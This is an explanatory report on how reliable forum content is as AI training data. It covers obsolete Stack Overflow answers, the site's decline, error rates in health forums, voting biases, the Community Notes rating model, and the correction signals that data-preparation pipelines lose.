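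The researchers judged that 63.8% of the confirmed obsolete answers still worked in some setting, typically with an older version of the software, and that the rest were no longer valid. Deleting old answers would hurt programmers who maintain old systems. Stating which version an answer applies to would be better, and a language model would need the same information to choose between two answers that were each correct when written.

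### Which subjects age fastest

Stack Overflow's users tag questions with the language or technology involved. Complaints that an answer was obsolete were most common under node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, where they affected 0.36% of answers. The next highest rates were 0.34% for ajax, a technique for updating part of a web page, and 0.32% each for android and objective-c, which was for years the main language for iPhone apps. All four tags concern web or mobile development. Android changed often, with 16 major releases in ten years.

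A tag's position could also depend on its readers, because a tag with alert readers will draw more complaints than one whose readers stay silent. Among tags with at least 1,000 answers, the number of answers had almost no correlation with the rate of complaints (−0.049). Larger communities might draw fewer complaints if they kept their answers more current, but they might also have more people looking for faults.

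Changes to outside libraries caused 31.7% of the confirmed cases and changes to programming languages another 30.9%. References that no longer worked, such as dead links, accounted for 15.5%, and outdated tools for 12.9%. In most cases, an answer became obsolete because someone else changed software it relied on, and its author may never have heard about the change.

### Fewer people to keep answers current

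The number of new questions on Stack Overflow each month has fallen by about 99% since the release of ChatGPT. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, reports these monthly totals from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
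| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions. Moderators have had longer to delete old questions than recent ones, so the true fall is probably a little steeper.

Chatbots can't be the only cause, since the monthly total had already fallen 47% from its peak before ChatGPT's release. 虎嗅网's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) attributes part of the decline to strict moderation, under which nearly half of new users' questions were closed or marked down. But the decline became much faster soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites an estimate that activity fell by 25% in the first six months, with the largest drops in the most widely used languages.

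Easy questions on Stack Overflow have declined most, but harder ones have declined too. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) used an AI classifier on 54,600 questions and found that the share of basic questions fell from about 33% before generative AI to 6.7% three years after its release. Combined with the monthly totals, these shares imply that questions above the basic level fell by about 95%, from roughly 73,000 in November 2022 to 3,900 in December 2025.

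Old answers depend on people who answer, comment and edit, and they are doing less of this as well. Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025), in *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, found that answering and commenting fell along with posting. Activity on some topics, including certain frameworks and libraries, did not fall significantly at first, but a year after ChatGPT's release the decline was general. Amir (2026), in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, reports that experts are among those leaving.

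Some sites may have started losing experts earlier. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) covers ten years of a sister site about Ethereum, a blockchain platform. It found that highly rated users wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 but only 10.9% in 2022, a drop that came mostly before chatbots could have had any effect. Questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the median wait for a first answer grew over the years from 3.35 to 12.83 hours.

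Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community argues that people have changed how they access the site's knowledge, but that the knowledge has not disappeared (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). The old answers are still there, but they continue to age. Fewer posts mean fewer new mistakes, but the fall in questions does not slow obsolescence, which depends on how many old answers there are and how quickly the software changes.

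The direct effect on updates may be modest, because updates were already rare. In the 2017 data, 79.5% of confirmed obsolete answers stayed unchanged even after a complaint. If editing stopped, that share would rise to 100%, and uncorrected answers would accumulate about 26% faster (100 ÷ 79.5 ≈ 1.26).

Losing comments that flag obsolete answers could matter more. Of the people who noticed obsolete answers, the largest group (38.2%) had not previously taken part in the discussion, and many had presumably found the page while looking for help. Programmers who now ask a chatbot instead never see the page, so they can't leave a warning on it. An obsolete answer may then have no critical comments only because nobody has tried it lately, and readers or programs that collect training data may accept it as sound.

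Nobody has yet measured the extent of this. Jallow and Bugiel's newest data are from September 2023, and most of their comparisons stop in June 2022, before ChatGPT. For software released since then, the larger problem may be missing answers. Zhang and colleagues found commenters explaining what had replaced an old function, but Stack Overflow now gets fewer than 1,000 questions a month, so many new versions will get no such discussion there.

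## False statements and replies in discussion forums

On most discussion forums, only the author or a moderator can change a post, whereas Stack Overflow users can edit one another's answers, though they seldom do. Two skincare forums on Reddit ask readers to report harmful advice but add that "well-intended but incorrect advice should not be reported" (Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*). An honest mistake therefore usually stays up, but the thread can still be reliable if someone replies with an accurate correction and the reader reads far enough to see it.

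### Corrections on a breast cancer mailing list

Esquivel and colleagues found that 10 (0.22%) of the 4,600 postings to a breast cancer mailing list from January to April 2005 were false or misleading. Other participants corrected seven of the 10, after an average of 4 hours and 33 minutes. Each correction came within three further postings, and the times ranged from just over two hours to just over nine.

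At most 10 of the 1,378 threads (0.7%) contained a false statement, and at most three (0.2%) left one uncorrected. Seven of the 10 false statements were corrected, but that share is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 40% to 89%. One person also made three of the seven corrections, all about drug expiry. Three of the six people who corrected mistakes had posted false statements themselves, so they weren't a separate group of experts. Both the people who made mistakes and those who corrected them were among the list's most active members.

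The list was unusually well suited to catching mistakes because every posting went by email to about 500 people affected by breast cancer, some 310 of whom wrote in a typical month. On an open forum, knowledgeable readers have to come across a thread before they can correct a mistake in it. *Analysis of Answers to Queries among Anonymous Users with Gastroenterological Problems* (Kamiński, Borger and colleagues, 2020) examined a Polish forum where people could ask about digestive problems without registering. Only 43% of its 2,717 threads received a relevant reply.

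Accuracy may also depend on the disease. Funda Meric-Bernstam, one of the mailing-list study's authors, said that online information about breast cancer was more accurate than other health information, according to Medical Xpress (2008). Dhatariya suspected that people know less about rarer diseases, but the evidence is mixed. *Quality and Misinformation About Health Conditions in Online Peer Support Groups* (Treadgold, Coulson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 articles and found that most of the information about sickle cell disease was inaccurate, but that there was little misinformation about microtia, a rare malformation of the ear. The review also found more misinformation about life-threatening conditions than about others, so the seriousness of a disease may matter more than its rarity.

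### Errors per posting and errors per piece of advice

The 4,600 messages include thanks and words of comfort, so the error rate among messages that make a medical claim must be higher than 0.22%. The rate per claim is probably higher too, since the messages are unlikely to have averaged more than one medical claim each. Esquivel and colleagues also didn't count anything phrased as a question or an opinion, so "I believe that this vitamin shrinks tumours" would not have counted as false.

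In another patient forum, the rate of bad advice depends heavily on whether it is calculated from all comments or only from medical advice. Knoepke, Slack and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Medical Advice Provided Between Members of a Web-Based Message Board*, examined two years of discussions among people with implanted defibrillators, devices that correct dangerous heart rhythms. They found 82 pieces of medical advice and judged 20 (24%) inappropriate for most patients. The board's 234 users wrote an average of 2.74 comments each, or about 640 in total, so there were about 3 pieces of inappropriate advice per 100 comments. If the same proportion of breast cancer postings had given advice, about 590 would have done so, and the 10 false ones would be 1.7% of them.

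Three other studies allow the same comparison:

- Kamiński and colleagues sorted 3,550 replies into rational, neutral, harmful and unrelated to the problem. Replies that played down a warning sign, such as blood in the stool, counted as harmful.
- Farrell (2018), in *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments*, compared parents' advice on two forums with medical reference works. Farrell, a librarian, did all the rating alone.
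- Høj, Thomsen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of information quality in the largest Danish Facebook group*, classified 7,515 comments about asthma, allergies and eczema. They called a comment misleading if it contained at least one wrong or unproven detail.

| Forum | What counted as wrong | Share of all replies | Share of replies with advice or information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator board | Inappropriate for most patients | 3% | 24% |
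| Polish digestive forum | Harmful | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| BabyCenter | At least partly refuted | 11% | 16.2% |
| WhattoExpect | At least partly refuted | 3% | 6.3% |
| Danish Facebook group | Wrong or unproven | 12% | 52% |

Høj and colleagues say that 52% of the comments that encouraged a change of behaviour were misleading. The comments that encouraged a change numbered 1,698, or 23% of all comments. Useful comments (11%) and misleading comments (12%) also add up to 23%, so the two groups seem to be the same. The study's breakdown by topic adds up to 890 useful and 832 misleading comments, which would make the misleading share 48%. Either way, about half of the comments with any medical content contained something wrong or unproven.

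Much of the gap between the Danish group and the parenting forums probably comes from how unproven advice was classified. Farrell put advice that the reference works neither supported nor refuted into a separate "unproven" category, which held 23% of the advice on BabyCenter and 25% on WhattoExpect. Counting this advice as misleading would raise the two forums' rates to about 39% and 31%.

These studies all concern health, so their rates may not apply to legal or financial advice. The right answer to a legal question often depends on the country and the year, which the person asking may not mention.

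### Ratings of whole threads and top replies

Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016), in *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, asked people to judge 25 entire threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox from Reddit, the parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. Eight doctors and nine people without medical qualifications returned 79 assessments. They rated a thread somewhat or very inaccurate in 11 assessments (14%) and suggested in three (4%) that it might lead someone to endanger their health.

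The 11 low ratings for accuracy were spread over six threads, only one of which most raters considered inaccurate. In that thread, a parent posted a photo of a child's spots and asked whether they were chickenpox. Some of the replies were wrong, but others advised seeing a doctor, and the parent did. In another thread, a mother asked whether to expose her five-month-old to chickenpox deliberately. Some parents saw little harm in it, and others warned against it. She concluded that the best age to catch the disease was between two and six. One doctor still gave the thread the lowest mark for accuracy.

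Cole and colleagues excluded questions with fewer than two replies, so they left out the threads where other users were least likely to contradict a mistake. In the forums Farrell studied, health questions on WhattoExpect had about five replies each, compared with 1.5 on BabyCenter, where a larger share of the advice was wrong. Farrell found that for most topics on which someone gave refuted advice, other replies gave supported advice, though not necessarily in the same thread. The finding therefore doesn't measure how often parents corrected one another.

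Bad advice can be more common in the threads where it matters most. On the Polish forum, 159 of the threads with replies mentioned a symptom that might indicate serious disease, and 42 of these (26%) received at least one harmful reply. Subtracting these threads from the totals gives a rate of about 4% for the others. Part of the difference arises because the definition of a harmful reply includes ignoring a warning sign, which is only possible when the question contains one.

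Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues assessed only the highest-voted comment that offered a diagnosis on each of 300 Reddit posts with photos of skin problems. They asked three dermatologists for their own diagnoses, and in 31% of cases the comment's diagnosis matched none of them. The true share of wrong diagnoses could be higher or lower, because nobody examined the patients and the three dermatologists agreed with one another on only 52% of the posts. The dermatologists also saw the comment while judging the photo, which may have influenced them.

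Takizawa, Abedin and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Alignment of Reddit Peer Advice for Depression and Anxiety*, examined the top comments on 1,065 posts in Reddit's mental health forum. They concluded that the advice mostly agreed with clinical guidelines, though in crises it sometimes lacked urgency. About a third of the advice was to seek professional help, which is hard to get wrong. But they compared types of advice, rather than individual comments, with the guidelines, so a comment that recommended the wrong drug could fall under "medication and treatment", a type that guidelines support. The study therefore gives no error rate. It also can't show whether anyone objected to bad advice, because the researchers didn't collect the replies.

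### How often readers dispute a claim, and how often they are wrong

Treadgold and colleagues cite three articles in which users of support groups corrected one another, but their review doesn't report how often this happened. The mailing-list study gives a correction rate for false statements but doesn't count objections to true ones. Vithanage, Ransom and colleagues (2025) measured both in an experiment reported in *Social Correction on Social Media*. They showed 150 students 20 tweets, half of them false. The students judged whether each tweet was true, wrote a comment disputing or endorsing it, and then said whether they would really have posted it.

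| | Comments students would have posted | On false tweets | On true tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputing the tweet | 323 | About 255 (79%) | About 68 (21%) |
| Endorsing the tweet | 342 | About 109 (32%) | About 233 (68%) |

Students would have disputed only 21% of the tweets they believed to be false, and about one in five of those disputes would have targeted a true tweet. After exclusions, the data included 2,842 judgements, roughly 1,420 of them about false tweets. A student who saw a false tweet therefore had about an 18% chance of disputing it and an 8% chance of endorsing it.

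A large audience can make up for this reluctance. If 10 people with the same habits read a false post independently, the chance that at least one disputes it is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or 86%. But the chance that at least one endorses it is also more than half, so many threads would contain both reactions. Real readers are probably less willing to object than the students were, because the students had already written their comments when they decided whether to post them.

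The 79% also depends on half the tweets being false. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts, 50 of them false (invented numbers), and one person reads each post and disputes true and false posts at the same rates as the students did. That person would correctly dispute about 9 of the 50 false posts (18%) and wrongly dispute about 46 of the 950 true ones (4.8%, from 68 disputes in roughly 1,420 judgements), so about five in six objections would be wrong. This is probably too pessimistic for a real forum, since the researchers had picked tweets that were likely to provoke comments, and most true posts are less contentious. Still, a reader can't tell how likely an objection is to be right without some idea of how often posts on that forum are wrong.

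People who reply may also differ from those who stay silent. Vithanage and colleagues cite research on raw milk in which people with false beliefs were more likely to comment than people with correct ones. Even broad agreement in a forum can be misleading. *R/DoctorsUK (Sampling Bias in Action)* compares 230 Reddit comments about a 2024 pay offer to junior doctors in England with the doctors' ballot. In the comments, 74% were for rejecting the offer, but 66% of voters accepted it.

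### Jokes, personal experience and covert promotion

Some forum posts mislead only when taken literally. If a person asks how to treat sunburn and someone answers "butter, obviously", most readers will recognise the joke. A program that processes only the text may miss it, and AI systems have repeated forum jokes as advice. None of the forum studies described above counted jokes or sarcasm separately. Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues mention that users of one of the skincare forums share jokes, but rated only comments that offered a diagnosis. In the Danish study, an obvious joke would probably have been among the 77% of comments that were neither useful nor misleading.

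Personal experience is much better documented than false statements. Høj and colleagues report that most comments in the Danish group offered support or personal stories. On WhattoExpect, 43% of replies to health questions included support, follow-up questions or general comments, compared with 27% on BabyCenter. A parent who writes that a rash cleared up after the family gave up dairy may be telling the truth, but the story doesn't show that dairy caused the rash. Farrell warns that parents may pass on a doctor's advice about their own child that may not suit another.

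On the defibrillator board, 20% of the advice lacked the context needed to judge it. One member assured another that the pacemaker in his implant didn't limit his heart to 80 beats a minute, which may be true for only some patients. Knoepke and colleagues found that specific advice was often worse than general advice. For anyone using a forum to answer a detailed question, the most relevant post may therefore be one of the least reliable.

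Covert promotion is advertising disguised as an ordinary user's recommendation. Kamiński and colleagues searched for it by checking for replies with identical text. They found 22 that advertised a brand of probiotic, or 0.6% of all replies, although they couldn't tell whether the motive was commercial. This probably underestimates covert promotion, because a search for duplicates would miss advertisers who word each recommendation differently. The lead author was affiliated with Sanprobi, a Polish probiotics company, so the researchers had an interest in the subject. Open promotion can be far more common. In *Social Media in Communicating Health Information* (2015), Al Mamun, Ibrahim and Turin put 21.3% of 164 recent posts from Facebook groups about high blood pressure in a product-related category.

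## What votes and accepted answers measure

A reader who can't tell which of two replies is right may compare their scores (upvotes minus downvotes). AI developers make a similar comparison when they use votes as preference data. Correctness affects a score, since people who try a method and find it fails can vote it down. But the score also depends on how many people saw the post and their other reasons for voting.

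### What goes into a score

The expected score of a post is:

expected score = viewers × (share who upvote − share who downvote)

A flawed answer can score higher than a correct one because more people have seen it, even if a smaller share of them upvoted it. As an invented example, suppose 2,000 people see a correct answer, and 3% upvote it while 0.5% downvote it. Its score is 50. Suppose 10,000 people have seen a flawed answer posted a day earlier, and 1.5% upvoted it while 0.5% downvoted it. Its score is 100.

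The share of readers who vote a post up or down depends on more than whether it is correct. People may reward a clear explanation, a joke or an answer that already looks popular. If the site sorts posts by score, a few early upvotes also move a post up the page, where more people see it. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which sorting by popularity led to very inconsistent outcomes because small early differences grew.

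An early answer may also be a good one. *The myopia of crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2017) cites research showing that the first people to answer a Stack Overflow question tend to have higher reputations, the points users earn mainly from others' upvotes. An early answer's high score could therefore reflect its author's skill, the longer time it has been visible, or both.

### One artificial vote

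A comment with many upvotes may keep getting more because it is good or because earlier votes influence later voters. To separate these effects, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a five-month experiment on a social news site, where people share links and discuss them. Software randomly gave each new comment one upvote, one downvote or no vote. Most of the 101,281 comments received no artificial vote and served as controls.

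The comments had more than 10 million views and 308,515 ratings, according to Gizmodo's *How Upvote/Downvote Sites like Reddit Breed Irrational Herd Behavior*. That is about three ratings per comment and at most about three per 100 views, so a typical score reflected the opinions of very few readers.

An artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment. This increase is relative, so a hypothetical 5% chance of an upvote would rise to 6.6%. Final ratings were 25% higher on average. The chance of a very high rating rose by 30%, according to MIT News. Users didn't correct the inflated scores with extra downvotes, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Meta*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

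In a 2013 *Science* paper on social influence bias, Taylor and his colleagues found that an artificial downvote had almost no lasting effect on a comment's score. Some people added their own downvotes while others upvoted the comment to correct it, and the two reactions cancelled out. The researchers found little evidence that the artificial votes attracted a different kind of voter. At least part of the artificial votes' effect came from people changing their opinions.

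The effect of an upvote was small in absolute terms. Comments received about three ratings each, so the average score can't have been much above three, and an increase of a quarter would be less than one point. A point could change the order of two answers with scores of 2 and 3, but it would make little difference to an answer with a score of 400. Upvotes attracted further upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society, but the researchers detected no such effect in IT, economics, general news or "fun", so the result may not apply to programming answers.

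Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014, with partly opposite results. They voted on posts and comments at random, waited four days and subtracted their own vote from the final score. An upvote raised the scores of posts by 11% on average, and a downvote lowered them by 5%. For comments, an upvote had no clear effect, but a downvote lowered the final score by 37%.

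The difference could come from how the two sites ordered comments. The site in the 2013 experiment didn't sort them by popularity, so people still saw a downvoted comment and could correct its score. Reddit ranks comments partly by score and by default shows only the top 200, so a downvote can hide a comment from the people who might have upvoted it.

The Reddit comment data also has a problem. Each treatment was supposed to be equally likely, but 35,704 comments received an upvote and only 28,952 were controls, a much larger gap than the few hundred that chance would produce. The paper also gives two totals for the comments, 96,486 and 128,316, so some may have dropped out of the analysis. If they dropped out at different rates across the groups, the 37% could be wrong. The results for posts are more trustworthy because those groups were almost equal in size.

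### Answer order and voters' effort

The order of answers on a page affects which ones people choose, even when the order has nothing to do with quality. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, paid 498 people to pick the most correct answer to each of ten questions about English. The questions and answers came from a site in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. Each participant saw either two or eight answers per question, in random order. Some participants also saw a made-up score beside each answer, which they thought showed how many people had chosen it before. For these participants, the answers were sorted by score.

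When participants saw eight answers with scores, they chose one of the top four 68% of the time, compared with about 50% if order had no effect. With two scored answers, they chose the top one 58% of the time. Without scores, they still favoured the higher answers in a list of eight but slightly preferred the second of two, which the researchers couldn't explain.

The text of the answers mattered too. When votes were averaged over all positions, participants who saw scores and those who didn't favored much the same answers (the correlation was 0.67 for two answers and 0.80 for eight). A site could therefore get more informative votes by showing answers in random order and hiding their scores at first, as the researchers suggest.

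A change to Stack Overflow allowed Burghardt and colleagues to test whether an answer's position affects its votes. Until August 2009, the site listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and after that it ordered them randomly. On pages with about 15 answers, the older of two tied answers got about 45% of the pair's votes when it always came first, and about 35% when the order was random. Random ordering put it first half the time, so 35% is the average of its shares in first and second place. Its share in second place must therefore have been about 25%, which means that moving up one place nearly doubled it. The effect was weaker on pages with few answers, which may explain why an earlier analysis that combined all pages found no significant effect.

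Voters seem to rely on such shortcuts more when they have more to read. In a 2017 study, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues examined votes on 250 Stack Exchange sites. The best predictors of a vote were an answer's place on the page and its share of all the words in the answers, and both became more important as the number of answers grew. When a question had enough answers, a model given only their order predicted votes about as well as one also given their length, readability, links and their authors' reputations.

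Careful voters could also produce this pattern. The sites put high-scoring answers first, so people who read everything and voted for the best answer would often choose the top one. People who vote on long pages may also differ from those who vote early. The 2009 change is stronger evidence because the site changed the order of the answers without changing their content.

### Scores of secure and insecure answers

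The most direct comparison of scores with correctness, in this case security, uses the Java security answers that Fischer and colleagues studied. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, and the secure ones 5. But a test comparing the ranks of the scores rather than their averages found no significant difference (P = 0.97). A few very popular insecure answers must therefore account for much of the gap, and a typical insecure answer scored about the same as a typical secure one.

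Insecure answers had higher average scores partly because their pages had about twice as many views. Their average score divided by average views was still higher, at roughly 0.38 points per 1,000 views compared with 0.27 for secure answers. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people upvoted insecure code because it was a simple fix. Insecure answers also tended to be slightly older, which gave them more time to collect votes.

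An author's reputation and the repetition of a snippet were little better as guides to security. Users with at least 20,000 reputation points wrote 208 of the answers, and 34% of these were insecure, compared with 45% overall. These users' expertise may have been in other areas of programming. The largest group of near-identical insecure snippets appeared in 32 answers. One included a warning against using the code in a real product and six had a comment about the weakness, but nothing in the other 25 indicated a problem.

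*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), an earlier study of code copied into Android apps, also concluded that Stack Overflow's feedback system doesn't give users reliable information about security.

Security is especially hard for voters to judge, because insecure code often runs without any visible problem. Scores might separate working code from broken code much better, but these studies didn't test that. Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues assessed only the highest-voted diagnosis for each Reddit post about a skin problem, so they didn't test whether votes help users find the right diagnosis.

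### What acceptance records

Only the person who asked a question can accept an answer. Stack Overflow's help page, *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, explains that acceptance means the answer worked for that person, who might not switch to a better answer if one appears later. Acceptance is therefore evidence that the answer solved one person's problem on the software they had at the time, but not that anyone compared it with the alternatives or that it still works.

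In the Stack Exchange data for 2009 to 2014, 42% of questions had only one answer, so there was nothing to compare it with, according to *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016), the preprint of the 2017 study. The answer that the asker later accepted came a median of about four and a half hours after the question.

In Fischer and colleagues' sample, accepted answers were about as likely to be insecure as the others. Askers had accepted 297 of the 785 secure answers (38%) and 239 of the 644 insecure ones (37%). As a result, 45% of accepted answers were insecure, the same share as among all answers. In one case, the asker accepted a 2011 answer that used DES, a weak encryption method. Commenters later pointed out the problem, and someone posted a secure alternative in 2013.

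Askers also have less experience than voters, on average. Users need 15 reputation points to upvote, but anyone who asks a question can accept an answer. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues could predict askers' choices more accurately than voters' choices from shortcuts such as page order, and they suggest that the highest-scoring answer may be a better standard of quality than the accepted one. The correlation between score and acceptance in the preprint is only 0.1 to 0.2, so the two signals often differ.

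Votes and acceptance aren't independent. People were more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, especially when there were many answers. Part of this may be an effect of position, because Stack Overflow used to put the accepted answer at the top of the page. It now sorts answers by score, but those scores still include votes from the earlier period. Counting a high score and acceptance as separate endorsements would therefore overstate the evidence.

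### How Community Notes rewards agreement

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter), uses ratings differently. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. A note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree with one another both rate it helpful. X developed the system under the name Birdwatch, and *Birdwatch* (2022) is the original paper on it. The basic model predicts the rating that a person u will give a note n:

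predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful).

- μ is a baseline for all ratings.
- i_u is the rater's generosity. It is high for someone who rates most notes helpful.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's, each a positive or negative number. Their product raises the predicted rating when the signs match and lowers it when they differ.
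- i_n is the note's helpfulness once the other terms have accounted for generosity and viewpoint. This number decides whether the note appears.

The program estimates viewpoints without data on the raters' politics. It starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them until the predicted ratings are as close as possible to the real ones, so people who rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoints. A penalty on large values keeps a few ratings from having too much influence. The penalty is heavier for i_n than for the viewpoints, so the program uses viewpoint to explain a pattern where it can before raising i_n.

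In an invented example, eight raters have a viewpoint of +1 and two have a viewpoint of −1. All ten are equally generous (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.3. Two notes each receive helpful ratings from eight of the ten raters.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the eight raters at +1 | 8 (100%) | 6 (75%) |
| Helpful ratings from the two raters at −1 | 0 (0%) | 2 (100%) |
| Plain share of helpful ratings | 80% | 80% |
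| Note's viewpoint, f_n | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Note's helpfulness, i_n | 0.2 | 0.575 |

For note A, the model has to predict 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. That requires 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0. Adding the two equations gives 0.6 + 2 × i_n = 1, so i_n is 0.2 and f_n is 0.5. The same steps for note B, with 0.75 and 1 on the right-hand side, give 0.575 and −0.125. The original threshold for showing a note was an i_n of about 0.40, so only note B would appear, although a simple vote would have tied them. (The example ignores the penalty, which would shrink these values, and a real note needs more than two ratings from the other side to be convincing.)

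The model still measures agreement rather than truth. It can pass a false note that both sides believe and fail a true note that one side dislikes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, cites evidence that accurate notes are less likely to appear on more polarising subjects, such as national elections.

### Accuracy and delay of Community Notes

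Notes seem to be accurate on at least one contentious subject, COVID-19 vaccines. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on the vaccines accurate. Much of what vaccine notes say can be checked against published evidence, so the figure may be lower for notes on politics.

*Fact-check?* (2026) instead examines which posts get a note, using 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. A note flagging the post was displayed on 7.0% of those Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Most of this difference arose before anyone rated a note. Volunteers wrote such notes on 25.4% of the inaccurate posts and 10.0% of the accurate ones, a ratio of 2.5. Among posts with such a note, one was displayed on 27.5% of the inaccurate posts and 15.5% of the accurate ones, a ratio of 1.8. These ratios are approximate because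 Grok makes mistakes and users don't choose posts to check at random.

A visible note is therefore some evidence that a post is wrong, but a missing note means very little, since 93% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate had none. The requirement for agreement leaves most notes unpublished. The four-year review found that 91% of posts with a proposed note never showed one. Among notes on health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% never got beyond the status "Needs More Ratings", and *Better with Experience* (2026) found that only 10.1% ended up rated helpful.

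Notes that do appear usually arrive late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports these delays:

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| From writing a note to its being rated helpful | 6.2 hours | 21.7 hours |
| From a post to its first helpful note | 15.3 hours | 65.7 hours |

According to the four-year review, a post typically reaches 80% of its audience within about 15 hours. Only 13.5% of helpful notes appear before a post has had half of its exposure. The delay matters less to someone who collects posts months later, provided that their copy includes the notes.

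Writing notes faster may not help much, because notes still have to wait for ratings. X has let AI programs write notes since July 2025. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that the number of notes submitted rose by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore hardly changed (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03).

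## What is lost when pages become plain text

Votes, notes and replies can help a language model only if they are still in the text it learns from. Such correction signals can disappear at each of the five steps developers usually follow to prepare web pages for pre-training: taking a snapshot, extracting the text, filtering it, removing duplicates and cutting the rest into passages.

The largest AI companies publish little about how they turn web pages into plain text, so the best evidence comes from open collections. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) documents one in detail, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text from 30 sources. Wikis and Stack Exchange sites supplied about 23% of the text used to train Comma, a model built from this collection.

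### From web page to passage

Suppose a wiki article gives 1871 as the year a lighthouse opened. A tag beside the date marks it as disputed, and a footnote cites a local newspaper. The edit history shows that editors have twice changed the year to 1817 and back. On the talk page, where editors discuss the article, someone argues for 1817 on the strength of a parish record. (The example is invented.)

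The edit history is usually the first thing lost. Kandpal and colleagues downloaded the English-language wikis of the Wikimedia Foundation in March 2025 and kept only the latest version of each page, so their copy would not show that the lighthouse's date had ever changed. *WikiSTAR* (2026) lists real changes of this kind. In 2014, for example, the number of well-known ports given in an article on computer networking changed from "about 250" to 1,024. A snapshot can also preserve a bad edit that somebody reverted a few minutes later.

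The archive that Kandpal and colleagues used for GitHub discussions doesn't record edits, so their collection has each comment as its author first posted it. If a programmer later edited a comment to fix a mistake, the collection still contains the mistake.

The collection also draws on 52 snapshots of web pages that Common Crawl, a public archive, made between 2013 and 2024. A model can't distinguish advice written in 2013 from advice written ten years later unless the page's text includes its date or the developer supplies it.

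Wikipedia's editors write in a markup language that has codes for warning tags and footnotes. Kandpal and colleagues converted this markup to plain text. They don't say whether they kept the tags and footnotes, but such conversions normally drop both. If theirs did, the sentence about the lighthouse would look the same as one that nobody had questioned.

Some developers keep wiki talk pages in their training data, and *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) also describes including them. But wikis store an article and its talk page separately. Unless the developer joins them, an argument for a particular date, such as 1817, may appear in the training data far from the claim it concerns.

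Stack Exchange pages lose less. Kandpal and colleagues put each question in one document with its answers and all the comments, so an objection stays close to the answer it criticizes. They list the accepted answer first and sort the others by votes. This preserves the ranking, but they don't mention keeping the scores, so a reader may not be able to tell whether the second answer had 400 votes or 3.

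For ordinary web pages, the researchers used a program that looks for the main content and discards menus and other boilerplate. Such programs can mistake readers' comments for boilerplate. For the recipe site Foodista, they added the comments back to the end of each article.

Developers filter out documents that seem too short, badly written or offensive. In the Common Pile, this step removed about three-quarters of the Wikimedia pages but only 37% of their text, so the discarded pages were mostly short. A minimum length would exclude a talk page with one line about a wrong date, although Kandpal and colleagues don't report how many talk pages this step removed.

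They also applied a toxicity filter to GitHub threads and to wikis outside Wikimedia. A rude comment may correctly point out a mistake. If the filter judges whole threads, removing the comment also removes the mistake, but if it judges each comment separately, it may remove only the correction and leave the mistake in the data.

Filtering can be irreversible. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of multilingual models, reports that the developers excluded web documents with a quality score below 0.8 and did not keep the original data. Anyone who later wants the missing signals would have to collect the pages again, some of which will have changed or disappeared.

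To remove duplicates, Kandpal and colleagues kept one copy of each web address and removed pages that shared at least 80% of their n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n words. A corrected page can therefore count as a duplicate of the uncorrected one. If n is 13, for example, a 500-word page contains 488 n-grams, and changing one word alters at most 13 of them, so the two versions still share at least 97%. Kandpal and colleagues don't say which copy they kept, and their rule doesn't depend on which is correct.

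The surviving version of a page can have more influence than a single page would suggest, because a model may be trained on it several times. Comma's training went through the Wikimedia and Stack Exchange text six times.

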